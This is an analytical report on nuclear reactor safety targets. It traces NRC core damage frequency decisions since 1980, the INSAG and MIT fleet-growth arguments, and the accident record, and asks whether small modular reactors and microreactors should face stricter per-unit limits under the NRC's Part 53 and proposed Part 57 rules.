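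At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff propose policies and up to five commissioners decide on them. An independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), advises the commissioners. The agency's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, traces the 1 in 10,000 figure to a trial proposal by the ACRS in 1980. Given threats such as earthquakes and sabotage, the committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that large-scale fuel melting was much rarer than that. It therefore wanted a separate limit on releases.

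The Commission adopted the core damage target of 1 in 10,000 for a trial period in 1983 but left it out of its final policy in 1986. That policy has two numerical objectives, which limit the risk to individuals living near a plant rather than the national total. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

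In 1989 NRC staff proposed a core damage frequency (CDF) target of 1 in 100,000 for future standardised plants. In January 1990 they again defended it as consistent with the Commission's policy, in NRC's *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues and Their Relationship to Current* (1990). General Electric had already committed to the same figure for a new boiling water reactor, and the Electric Power Research Institute, the US utilities' research body, had put it in its requirements for new plants. The institute called it an "investment protection goal", because core damage can ruin a reactor even if nobody outside is hurt.

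The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) opposed making the stricter figure a requirement. In *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor Certification Issues and Their Relationship to Current Regulatory* (April 1990), the committee wrote that companies could work to tighter standards if they wished, but that the NRC should require only adequate safety, not the highest level possible. Two members, Harold Lewis and James Carroll, objected that the staff were already using goals that the Commission had not approved. They pointed out that any stricter goal is "consistent" with a looser one, so the staff could use this argument to tighten the rules more or less at will.

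The NRC's commissioners ruled on core damage targets twice in June 1990. In *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (1990), they accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage as a benchmark for judging regulations and decided that current and future reactors of the same class should have the same objectives. Eleven days later, in *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues and Their Relationships to Current* (1990), they voted four to one against a target of 1 in 100,000 for new designs. The dissenter, Kenneth Rogers, supported the stricter figure as a design target but not as an absolute requirement.

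The commissioners gave several reasons across the two decisions:

- They applauded the industry for aiming at 1 in 100,000 but would not turn a company's own objective into a requirement.
- They considered the results of risk calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. This objection applied equally to 1 in 10,000, which they also declined to make a requirement.
- They did not want core damage targets to make the overall safety policy stricter by stealth. The plants that the NRC had sampled already did better than the health objectives required.

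US law also requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection regardless of cost, but to weigh costs against benefits before requiring further improvements to existing plants. The commissioners wanted the safety goals to guide the staff on how far to go with such improvements, and the goals could not do that if they changed whenever reactor designs improved.

But the refusal was hard to reconcile with the Commission's target for large releases. It approved a large release frequency (LRF) of less than 1 in 1 million per year, and accepted that the containment might fail in one of ten core damage accidents. If every such failure caused a large release, a CDF of 1 in 10,000 would give an LRF of 1 in 100,000, ten times too high. The staff's rejected CDF target would have given exactly 1 in 1 million. The Commission's two targets were consistent only if most containment failures released too little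 to count as large, and it had not yet defined "large".

In 1993 the staff concluded that, whatever the definition, a limit of 1 in 1 million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The Commission agreed to end the work without settling on a definition.

In the decision that rejected the stricter CDF target, the Commission still approved several staff positions that went beyond existing rules. New designs would need a backup power source of a different type, stronger fire protection, a system to lower reactor pressure during an accident, and a cavity to hold debris from a melted core. The Commission also invited the staff to propose further requirements if experience with older designs showed a need.

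### A second attempt in 2010

Twenty years later, the staff were more concerned with keeping new reactors safe than with how safe they were at the start. The NRC lets owners change a plant if the added risk is small, measured mainly as an absolute increase in accident frequency. An increase that hardly matters at an old plant could multiply the risk at a much safer new one. In the NRC's *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2010), the staff asked the Commission to recognise the lower risk of new reactors and prevent owners from raising it significantly.

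The ACRS sided with the staff this time, according to NRC records. In March 2011, nine days before the Fukushima accident began, the Commission reaffirmed the existing safety goals for new plants and told the staff to keep using the existing framework while they did more analysis.

South Korea has the kind of rule the US staff wanted. If a plant's CDF is already below 1 in 1 million, the owner can make a change without detailed assessment only if the change less than doubles the CDF.

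Gregory Jaczko, then the NRC's chairman, suggested in his vote that the core damage figure might have to fall if other industries became safer, even if the health objectives stayed the same, because those objectives are fractions of other risks (recorded in NRC's *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors*). The target would then tighten automatically, but in step with other risks rather than the number of reactors. It could also loosen if other accidents became more common.

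### The goals under the 2025 executive order

The 1990 decisions still influence US rules. A draft of Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, would have turned the health objectives into numerical limits. One commissioner deleted that paragraph, citing the 1990 policy as one reason. The Commission approved the draft in part in NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2024). According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the proposed rule would instead require applicants to propose a measure of overall risk and show that their plant meets it.

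In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and reconsider its radiation limits. The order did not set a core damage target. The NRC has since proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing, and Power Magazine reported that the agency presents its reforms as making rules clearer without lowering safety.

In the July 2026 survey, the US targets were still 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases. Gordon and colleagues add that the NRC has since adopted a technology-neutral approach to licensing that uses measures of harm to people.

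The executive order also sets a goal of raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. With large reactors of about one gigawatt each, that would take roughly 400 reactors, up from 100. If every reactor exactly met the unchanged target, the expected number of core damage accidents would rise from one a century to four a century.

### Did the targets bind anyone?

The designers of large new reactors claim core damage frequencies (CDFs) far below all of these targets. Westinghouse calculated a CDF of about 1 in 2 million per year for its AP1000. Published estimates for the EPR, a French-German design, are between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 2 million. The AP1000 figure is about 20 times lower than INSAG's target for future plants and 200 times lower than the US benchmark. If the US Commission had adopted a target of 1 in 100,000 per year in 1990, both designs would have met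 it easily.

The real frequencies may be higher than the claimed ones. Holmberg and Knochenhauer found that calculated risks tend to rise as analysts include more kinds of accident and more detail, and a plant still being designed has no operating data of its own. But even if the real frequencies were ten times those claimed, both designs would meet the stricter target.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 may have influenced designers earlier, when utilities wrote it into their requirements for new plants. Manufacturers that wanted to sell reactors had a reason to meet it whether or not the NRC asked them to. If it did influence designers, the utilities did more to enforce it than the NRC did, because they had their own investment to protect.

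Designers probably had to do more to achieve practical elimination, because a low calculated frequency is not enough. WENRA noted that operating reactors typically lack containment features designed to cope with a core melt. The EPR has a special area beneath the reactor where a melted core can spread out and cool. WENRA's 2009 objectives can't have been the reason for this feature, since Finland and France were already building EPRs. The common safety approach that French and German advisers proposed for future reactors in 1993 is a more plausible influence.

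Stricter standards for new reactors can also affect old ones. France reviews its reactors every ten years and compares them with modern designs. Upgrades intended to bring its 900-megawatt reactors closer to the EPR, a newer design, included equipment to stabilise a melted core. The French regulator can make such improvements a condition of continued operation, although it has no numerical core damage target for existing plants.

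In Japan, operators already report core damage frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million, so a target of 1 in 10,000 would require no improvement. Zheng and colleagues fear that such an easy target would encourage complacency, while a strict limit of 1 in 1 million would tempt operators to adjust their calculations until they passed. They propose that each operator set a target below its plant's current calculated risk and revise it at every ten-year review. These targets would keep tightening at the same pace no matter how many reactors Japan built.

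## Was growth in the number of reactors the reason for the stricter targets?

Most of the stricter standards for new plants, like the targets proposed for Japan, had reasons unrelated to growth in the number of reactors. Regulators, advisers and utilities pointed to better designs, past accidents, public trust and the cost of losing a reactor.

The American physicist Alvin Weinberg and a 2003 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each multiplied the risk per reactor by a large future number of reactors to argue for a stricter target. INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group, made the same kind of calculation to explain a target it had already published.

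### Weinberg's world of 10,000 reactors

Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and shared in the patents for several early reactor types. He took his accident rate from the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, which put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

In the late 1970s, Weinberg, in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, applied this rate to a future that ran on breeders, reactors that make more fuel than they burn. With 1,000 large breeders, the United States could expect a meltdown every 20 years. Energy researchers had also drawn up scenarios with 10,000 breeders worldwide:

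10,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.5 meltdowns a year, or one every two years

Rasmussen estimated that about a quarter of meltdowns would badly breach the containment building, which would mean one breach every eight years. Weinberg thought a risk of 1 in 20,000 was acceptable for the operator of a single reactor but not for the system as a whole. Airlines had to ground every DC-10 if too many malfunctioned anywhere, and he expected the same to happen with breeders. The official US goal for breeders was 1 in 1 million, which would have meant one meltdown per century among 10,000 reactors. He thought meeting that goal would relieve much of the concern.

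After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Weinberg repeated the calculation for reactors in general in *Nuclear Energy*. If each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious accident per year, a fleet of 100 would have one every 200 years on average, and a fleet of 10,000 would have one every two years. He wrote that the location made little difference because "TV converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere." He credited the parallel with air travel to "Bo Lindstrom", evidently Lundberg, whose 1963 report he cited under the right name in *The future of nuclear energy* (1981). He thought air travel had survived because flying became safer and the public got used to occasional crashes, and he expected nuclear power to need both changes.

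*The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984) proposed that safety goals for new reactors should tighten as the number of reactors increased. It accepted, "somewhat arbitrarily", the NRC's proposed goal of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. At that rate, the 500 or so reactors expected by 2000 would have one meltdown every 20 years. The group thought the number of reactors might grow as much as tenfold in the following decades, which would shorten the interval to two years. Their proposal is the closest nuclear counterpart to the European rule for air traffic.

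Their main concern was investors. They judged that improved reactors would pose very little risk to the public even if there were several times as many, but that a meltdown at one plant would threaten everyone who had put money into nuclear power. In a 1983 talk with the same title, Weinberg said that utility presidents would not buy another reactor if they thought an accident might bankrupt the company. Three Mile Island had hurt nobody, but he put its cost at up to $2 billion to $3 billion. The argument for stricter targets therefore depended on both growth, which would make meltdowns more frequent, and the losses that each meltdown would cause investors.

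The proposal also looked affordable. The designers of Sizewell B, a British reactor, had calculated a meltdown frequency of about 1 in 1 million per year, and their extra safety measures added about 20% to the capital cost of the standard design. If the calculation was right, 5,000 such reactors would average about one meltdown every 200 years.

### INSAG's thousand plants

INSAG had published its stricter target for future plants in 1988. Four years later, in IAEA's *The Safety of Nuclear Power* (1992), it restated the target "in ordinary terms". There were about 425 nuclear plants at the time, and INSAG imagined a world with 1,000 plants of a future type:

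1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01 core damage accidents a year, or one every 100 years

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001 accidents a year that require protection off site, or one every 1,000 years

Accidents of the first kind would resemble Three Mile Island, where the containment held. The next table compares INSAG's example with three other fleets, assuming every plant exactly meets the target for its type.

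| Fleet | Core damage accidents | Accidents that require protection off site |
|---|---|---|
| 425 existing plants | one every 24 years | one every 235 years |
| 1,000 plants at the target for existing plants | one every 10 years | one every 100 years |
| 1,000 plants of the future type | one every 100 years | one every 1,000 years |
| 425 existing plants and 575 of the future type | one every 21 years | one every 207 years |

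Growth from 425 plants to 1,000 multiplies exposure by 2.35, so keeping the expected number of accidents constant would have required a core damage target of about 1 in 24,000 per year. INSAG's target was four times stricter than that, and the expected number of accidents would fall by 76%. The European air traffic target, by contrast, was meant to hold the total constant.

The total falls only if the old plants close or improve, as the last row of the table shows. Even a very safe new reactor adds some risk, so a target for new plants alone can slow the rise in accidents but can't reverse it. When an old plant closes, ten new ones can replace it without raising the total. The European air traffic target avoided this problem because it limited the accident rate of all traffic, not just traffic using new equipment.

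INSAG probably did not derive its target from a growth forecast. It asked for improvement by a round factor of ten on both core damage and releases, and tied this to its safety principles, not to a number of plants. The example with 1,000 plants came four years after the target. Chernobyl led INSAG to speed up its 1988 report.

In 1992 INSAG also explained why safety should improve further. The industry had a duty to be as safe as could reasonably be achieved, and the public evidently wanted nuclear power to be exceptionally safe. A slowdown in construction had also given designers time to build in the features that engineers had added piecemeal to older plants. INSAG did consider growth, and asked whether new plants would be safe enough if large-scale construction resumed. It wanted further improvements only if their cost was not disproportionate, since the same money might reduce risk more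 elsewhere.

### MIT's fifty years

MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003) explicitly assumed growth. It examined what nuclear power would need to make a real difference to carbon emissions. In its scenario, the world would have 1,000 to 1,500 reactors of 1,000 megawatts each by mid-century, up from the equivalent of 366. For growth to 1,000 gigawatts, it called for less than one serious release of radioactivity in 50 years, and concluded that accidents had to become ten times rarer.

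A rough version of the calculation assumes that the fleet grows steadily from 366 reactors to 1,000 over 50 years. The fleet then averages 683 reactors and accumulates about 34,000 reactor-years. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents is 3.4. Cutting the frequency tenfold reduces that number to 0.34.

Growth accounts for only part of this cut. Even without growth, 366 reactors would accumulate 18,300 reactor-years, with 1.8 expected core damage accidents. A cut by a factor of about 3.5 would have brought the growing fleet down to one expected accident, which still means a 63% chance of at least one. The tenfold cut lowers that chance to 29%.

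The cut needed also depends on how often core damage leads to a serious release. If large releases are ten times rarer than core damage, as in INSAG's targets, 3.4 core damage accidents would cause about 0.34 large releases, and the fleet would meet MIT's standard with no cut. The tenfold cut makes sense if planners place little trust in containment, or if they regard core damage as unacceptable even when nothing escapes, as Weinberg's investors would have.

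### Reasons that had nothing to do with numbers

Expected growth can prompt a call for stricter rules without determining how strict they should be. Gronlund, Lochbaum and Lyman wrote *Nuclear Power in a Warming World* (2007) for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, when climate change had revived interest in new reactors. They criticised the NRC for asking new reactors to be only as safe as existing ones and wanted it to require significantly safer designs. Their stated reason was commercial: under this policy, manufacturers could save money by trimming safety margins, and safer designs struggled to compete.

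The table lists the main reasons behind each call for a stricter standard, including several from the history of nuclear targets since 1988.

| Who wanted a stricter standard | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues, 1984 | More reactors would mean more frequent meltdowns, which would threaten all investors |
| INSAG, 1988 and 1992 | Known safety principles made it achievable; the industry had a duty to improve and the public wanted it |
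| US utilities, by 1990 | Core damage could ruin the owner's investment |
| NRC staff, 1990 | The stricter figure was consistent with the Commission's policy |
| MIT, 2003 | A much larger fleet should have less than one serious release in 50 years |
| Gronlund and colleagues, 2007 | Manufacturers should not profit from thinner safety margins |
| NRC staff, 2010 | Owners should not be able to erode the safety of new reactors |
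| European Union, after 2011 | The Fukushima accident |

Only the 1984 and 2003 proposals depend on the number of reactors, and neither came from a regulator. This is not surprising, since both covered the world's reactors, while a national regulator controls only those in its own country. Finland, for example, can't offset new reactors in China by tightening its own limit.

### Three accidents or five damaged reactors

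All these calculations assume that reactors meet their targets. The operating record of older plants provides a rough check, but the result depends on what counts as an accident and which reactors are included.

In 1992, INSAG counted one severe core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 5,000 reactor-years at plants cooled and moderated with water. That count excluded Chernobyl, which was moderated with graphite. IMechE, Britain's professional body for mechanical engineers, counted three meltdowns in 14,000 reactor-years before Fukushima. Its count included the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons.

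*Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* (Fuller, 2011) reposts a New York Times report on a much longer list of accidents. The report gives a rate of 11 core damage accidents in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,309. The list goes back to a test reactor near Los Angeles in 1957 and includes Fermi 1, an early breeder reactor near Detroit.

Civil reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. The three best-known core damage accidents at power stations were Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Fukushima damaged three cores, so the three accidents involved five reactors. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals that assume the events are independent.

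| Count | Events | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per event | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, water reactors, 1992 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 900 to 200,000 |
| IMechE, before Fukushima | 3 | 14,000 | 4,700 | 1,600 to 23,000 |
| Fuller, long list, 2011 | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 | 700 to 2,600 |
| Major accidents to date | 3 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 2,300 to 32,000 |
| Reactors damaged in them | 5 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,700 to 12,000 |

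The last range is too narrow, because the same tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. Counting by reactor is better for comparing with CDF, but counting by accident is better for estimating how often the public will hear of a disaster.

Reactors that exactly met INSAG's target for existing plants, one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, would average two events in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more would be 32%, so the three major accidents are consistent with the target. Counting each damaged Fukushima reactor separately gives five events. The chance of five or more would be only 5%, but this overstates the evidence against the target because the Fukushima failures were not independent.

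*General Conclusions* uses the longer list to argue that the real rate is 10 to 100 times higher than analysts calculate. The gap is much smaller without the early and experimental reactors, which INSAG's target was never meant to cover.

The record looks worse for releases. INSAG wanted accidents that require protection off site to happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, we would expect 0.2 such accidents so far, and the chance of two or more would be about 2%. Chernobyl and Fukushima both led to large evacuations. If we leave out Chernobyl because of its unusual design, the chance of at least one accident is 18%, so Fukushima alone is weak evidence that the true rate is higher. Still, the record gives more reason to doubt that operators can contain accidents as well as INSAG hoped than to doubt its core damage figure.

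A rate averaged over the whole history may also overstate the risk at today's plants. INSAG cited an NRC researcher's study of accident precursors, which are failures that could have led to a severe accident if other defences had not worked. The study estimated that the chance of core damage at a US plant fell from about 1 in 1,000 per year before 1979 to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 by around 1990. The accident record can't confirm an improvement of that size. *The Aviation Paradox* notes that about 400 reactors were running before Fukushima, and that even a perfect record since the start of the nuclear age would have been about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require.

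Without safety improvements, adding reactors would make major accidents much more frequent. At a rate of one per 6,700 reactor-years, the 439 reactors operating in 2011 would have a major accident every 15 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have one every seven years. Under MIT's growth scenario, there would be about five in 50 years.

### The reactors nobody built

Most of the growth these authors had in mind did not happen. In the late 1970s, Weinberg's institute gave a low estimate of about 300 large reactors in the United States by 2000. The country still has only about 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, roughly a third of what that many large reactors would provide. In 1975, US utilities had 236 reactors in operation, under construction, on order or announced. In the 1984 report, Weinberg and colleagues counted 92 of these as cancelled or discontinued.

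Worldwide, the number of operating reactors rose from 277 in 1983 to about 425 in the early 1990s, then only to 439 by 2011. Keeping the total expected number of accidents per year constant would have required the accident rate per reactor to fall by 37% between 1983 and 2011, with almost all of the cut in the first decade. Capacity also barely changed after the MIT study. The world had the equivalent of 366 large reactors when MIT drew up its scenario, and 373 gigawatts shortly before Fukushima, according to IMechE.

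When construction stalled, INSAG kept its figures and European regulators asked for further improvements. If growth had been the main reason for stricter targets, regulators could have relaxed them instead. Stricter targets reduce the total accident rate more when the number of reactors isn't growing. If 425 plants of the future type replaced the 425 existing ones, INSAG's target would permit one core damage accident every 235 years, compared with one every 100 years in its example with 1,000 plants.

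The number of reactors may still grow, for example if the United States reaches its goal of 400 gigawatts by 2050. That would take about 400 large reactors, and keeping the expected number of core damage accidents at one per century would require an average frequency of 1 in 40,000 per reactor-year. The United States could come close to that without making its existing reactors safer. If 100 existing reactors stayed at 1 in 10,000 and 300 new ones met INSAG's target of 1 in 100,000, the expected number would be 1.3 per century.

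## Should small reactors built in large numbers face stricter limits per unit?

Bringing US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts would take about 300 new large reactors, 6,000 reactors of 50 megawatts, or 60,000 of 5 megawatts. Small modular reactors (SMRs) produce up to about 300 megawatts of electricity each, and manufacturers plan to build them in series. Microreactors produce a few tens of megawatts at most, and many would be built in factories. If utilities choose smaller reactors, the number of reactors can grow much faster than the amount of electricity they produce, and so can the expected number of accidents if the limit per reactor stays the same.

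Few such reactors exist yet. The NRC (2026) has approved construction of the first small modular reactor in the United States, the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River project. But the agency is already preparing for mass production. Its proposed Part 57 rule, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), includes a cost estimate that assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. Each applicant could ask to build any number of reactors of essentially the same design.

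### One gigawatt from 1, 20 or 200 reactors

Suppose a utility wants one gigawatt of capacity. It can build one large reactor, 20 modules of 50 megawatts or 200 microreactors of 5 megawatts. Assume that every reactor exactly meets INSAG's target for future plants, a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 100,000 per year, that accidents are independent, and that each core holds radioactive material in proportion to its power. Count the amount in the large core as 1 unit.

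| Plant | Core damage accidents | Material in each core | Expected material in damaged cores, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 MW | one every 100,000 years | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 20 × 50 MW | one every 5,000 years | 1/20 | 0.00001 |
| 200 × 5 MW | one every 500 years | 1/200 | 0.00001 |

The microreactors have 200 times as many accidents as the large reactors, but each accident involves a 200th of the material, so the last column doesn't change. With 100 gigawatts of capacity, roughly what the US has today, an accident would happen on average every 1,000 years with large reactors, every 50 years with modules and every five years with microreactors.

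Whether the limit per reactor should be stricter therefore depends on what the regulator wants to hold constant. To keep the number of accidents the same, each module must be 20 times as safe as the large reactor, and each microreactor 200 times as safe. To keep the expected amount of material in damaged cores the same, all three types of reactor can have the same limit.

A regulator who worries most about very large accidents could even justify a looser limit per unit. The Dutch limit on societal risk falls with the square of the number of deaths. If a regulator applied the same weighting to the amount of radioactive material released, an accident 20 times smaller could happen 400 times as often. Divided among twenty modules, that would allow each one 20 times the accident frequency of the large reactor. This only illustrates the weighting, since the Dutch limit applies to accidents with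 more than ten deaths, and many accidents at small reactors would cause none.

The assumption that radioactive material is proportional to power is also only approximate. The amount of short-lived material depends mainly on power, but caesium-137, which can make land uninhabitable for decades, builds up with the energy produced since the fuel was loaded. A microreactor that runs for many years without refuelling could hold more caesium-137 per megawatt than a large reactor.

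The amount of material that escapes matters more than the amount in the core. Some small designs use fuel made of tiny kernels coated with carbon and silicon carbide, and the NRC compares the coating to a miniature containment. If the coating works as designers expect, far less material would escape than in proportion to the core's size. But a plant without a conventional containment building has less to hold the material back if the coating performs worse than expected.

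### Module, site, megawatt or country

According to Gordon and colleagues, regulators have traditionally set safety goals for each reactor, largely because analysts did a separate probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) for each one. The next table shows the effect of taking an allowance of 1 in 100,000 per year for a large reactor and applying it to something other than a large reactor. It assumes that 20 modules share a site, each microreactor has its own site, and the country has 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. The national fleet gets the combined allowance of 100 large reactors, 1 in 1,000 per year, and that total stays fixed if capacity grows.

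| The allowance covers | Limit for a 50 MW module | Limit for a 5 MW microreactor | If capacity triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reactor | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No change |
| Each site | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | No change, if the new reactors go to new sites |
| Each 1,000 MW | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million | No change |
| The national fleet | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million | Three times stricter |

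Only the fleet allowance keeps the total permitted risk constant as reactors are added. A limit per megawatt stops developers from gaining a larger allowance by splitting one big reactor into many small ones, but the total still grows with nuclear capacity. A limit per site protects people who live near a site with many reactors, but it also gives developers a reason to spread reactors over more sites, which exposes more people to a smaller risk.

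Countries already differ on whether risk targets apply to each reactor or to the whole site. Britain's risk levels for people living nearby, and for accidents that kill 100 people, cover the whole site. South Korea applies its health goals to each reactor separately, and its goal for early deaths is a chance of 1 in 2 million per year. If 20 modules on one Korean site each only just met that goal, a neighbour could face a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year. In Britain, the combined risk from all 20 modules would have to stay within the levels set for one site.

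Limits on large releases can also miss accidents at small reactors. Canada, Finland and Japan define a large release partly or wholly as 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, whatever the reactor's size. A small reactor could release the same fraction of its caesium as a large one and stay below this threshold, so the accident would not count towards the target. Canada partly addresses this with a separate target for smaller releases. At new plants, releases that require temporary evacuation should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. But that target is per reactor, so 200 microreactors could together average about one such release every 500 years.

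None of the national criteria that Gordon and colleagues list limits the risk of a whole fleet. Britain's regulator once considered a national ceiling, and Weinberg proposed tightening goals as reactors multiplied, but neither idea became a rule.

### Failures that modules share

The gigawatt example assumes that modules fail independently. An earthquake, a flood or a fault in shared equipment could damage several at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Gordon and colleagues report that Fukushima increased interest in assessing whole sites. They list how several small reactors on one site affect each other among the open problems for PSA.

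Suppose that 10% of each module's core damage frequency (CDF) comes from events that damage all 20 modules, and the other 90% from independent failures. The plant would then have an accident in a single module about every 5,600 years and an accident in all 20 every million years. Only about one accident in 180 would involve all 20 modules, but it would damage as much generating capacity as an accident at the large reactor. If the regulator weights accidents by the square of their size, the 20-module accidents account for 69% of the weighted total.

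An analyst who studied one module at a time would miss this, because the calculated CDF is 1 in 100,000 per module whether the modules fail separately or together. If every failure were shared, the 20 modules would behave like one large reactor, with one accident every 100,000 years that damaged all of them.

The NRC certified a design close to this example in 2023, by the American company NuScale. It puts up to 12 modules of 50 megawatts each in a shared pool of water in one building. The NRC applied its usual core damage benchmark to each module and had NuScale look separately for accidents that could damage more than one. The pool can cool the modules without pumps, but they all depend on it.

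Factory production creates a shared risk even for reactors hundreds of kilometres apart. Suppose there is a 1% chance that designers have overlooked a fault that raises every unit's CDF from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year. Averaged over both possibilities, this roughly doubles the risk, but no actual fleet would experience that average. A fleet of 200 microreactors would have an accident on average every 500 years without the fault and every five years with it.

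Standardisation also makes such a fault easier to find. Two hundred identical reactors accumulate 1,000 reactor-years of experience in five years, whereas a single large reactor with the same fault would probably run for its whole life without revealing it. Warning signs short of core damage should appear even sooner. Under Part 57, once a manufacturer had a design change approved, operators could, under certain conditions, make it at every reactor of that type without separate approvals. Before the repair was ready, however, the regulator might have to make the hard decision to shut down every reactor of that type, much as airlines had to ground the DC-10.

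Remote operation could add another shared weakness. The NRC's proposal would let companies run reactors from off-site and manage standard operating programmes centrally. A software error or a cyberattack at one control centre might then affect many sites.

### The NRC's two new rules

The NRC has taken different approaches in its two new sets of licensing rules. One of them, Part 53, covers reactors of any size and technology, and the NRC published the final version on 30 March 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*. Companies can still choose the older licensing routes, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. Under Part 53, applicants propose their own overall risk measures and objectives. They rely heavily on PSA, which Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews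 for Future Rulemakings* predicts will cover the effects of having several modules. Part 53 can therefore deal with failures shared between modules at one plant. But each applicant is responsible only for its own plant, so nobody has to add up the risk of all the plants.

Part 57 would rely much less on PSA. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists a July 2025 paper from the agency's staff to the commissioners on licensing repeated microreactors, and the commissioners' reply that November. The proposed rule followed in May 2026. President Trump's 2025 executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule, but the rule was still a proposal in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported then that the first major reactor rule completed under the order was a different one, which lets companies reuse safety evidence from government demonstration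 reactors.

To qualify for Part 57, a design would have to pass two numerical tests:

- In a postulated accident, the most exposed member of the public outside the site must receive less than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), even if nobody evacuates or takes shelter. That is roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen.
- The reactor may contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium.

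Applicants could calculate the dose either by assuming a severe release, however unlikely, or by analysing the worst accident they consider credible. The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could end up with different site boundaries and different lists of safety equipment, depending on the method.

The 10-tonne fuel limit is a backup for accidents worse than those analysed. The NRC calculated that large US-type reactors start an operating cycle with about 71 to 154 tonnes of fuel. A large molten salt reactor had about 43 tonnes, and the other small or advanced designs the NRC examined had no more than 9.3 tonnes. Seven reactors at the limit would hold about as much fuel as the smallest of the large US-type cores. But fuel mass is an imperfect measure of danger, because the heat a core gives off after shutdown depends mainly on its power, and Part 57 sets no power limit. The NRC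 has asked whether a limit based on heat would work better.

Neither test limits how often accidents may happen. This may not matter much for one person near one reactor. Under the usual assumption that a dose of one sievert adds about a 5% chance of fatal cancer, 10 millisieverts adds 1 in 2,000. If such an accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the most exposed neighbour's added risk would be 1 in 20 million a year. The NRC's goal for cancer deaths near a nuclear plant is about 1 in 500,000 a year, so that neighbour's risk would reach the goal only with 40 such reactors on one site. This holds only if no accident is worse than the one the applicant analysed.

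Part 57 would require applicants to specify how many reactors a site may have and how they are arranged, describe any shared equipment, and assess whether building, running or dismantling one reactor could endanger another. The proposal has no similar limit on the number of reactors nationwide. If each of the 2,235 assumed applicants built just one reactor, all of them ran at the same time and each had a CDF of 1 in 100,000 per year, the country could expect core damage once every 45 years on average. At the US benchmark of 1 in 10,000, the average interval would be four and a half years.

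### Why smaller accidents might not need stricter limits

Supporters of lighter rules would say that these intervals don't reflect how much harm an accident would do. Core damage at a large reactor can force a city to evacuate, while nobody outside the site should need to evacuate if the reactor passes the dose test. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues for matching the regulatory burden to actual risk, and describes the proposal as a route for a narrow class of reactors that could do very little harm off site.

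Research reactors are a precedent, and some already operate in densely populated areas. Several groups urged the NRC to license microreactors in a similar way if their designers can show that an accident would have little effect at the site boundary. Bowen, an NRC official quoted in Power Magazine, considers the risk profile of microreactors closer to that of research and test reactors.

A small core also gives off less heat after shutdown, so it can often cool without pumps or operators. Kröger, Sornette and Ayoub (2020), in *Towards Safer and More Sustainable Ways for Exploiting Nuclear Power*, compared existing and proposed reactor types against a list of safety and sustainability requirements. They found that helium-cooled small modular reactors came closest to meeting the requirements, although no design convincingly met them all.

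Strict limits could also increase the overall risk. Much of the cost of proving a reactor safe is the same whether it produces 5 megawatts or 1,000. A microreactor that had to meet a limit of 1 in 20 million would have to spread that cost over a 200th of the electricity. Utilities might then build large reactors instead, whose accidents can do the most damage. The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save industry and the agency between $3.8 billion and $11.8 billion, or about $1.7 million to $5.3 million per applicant, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings.

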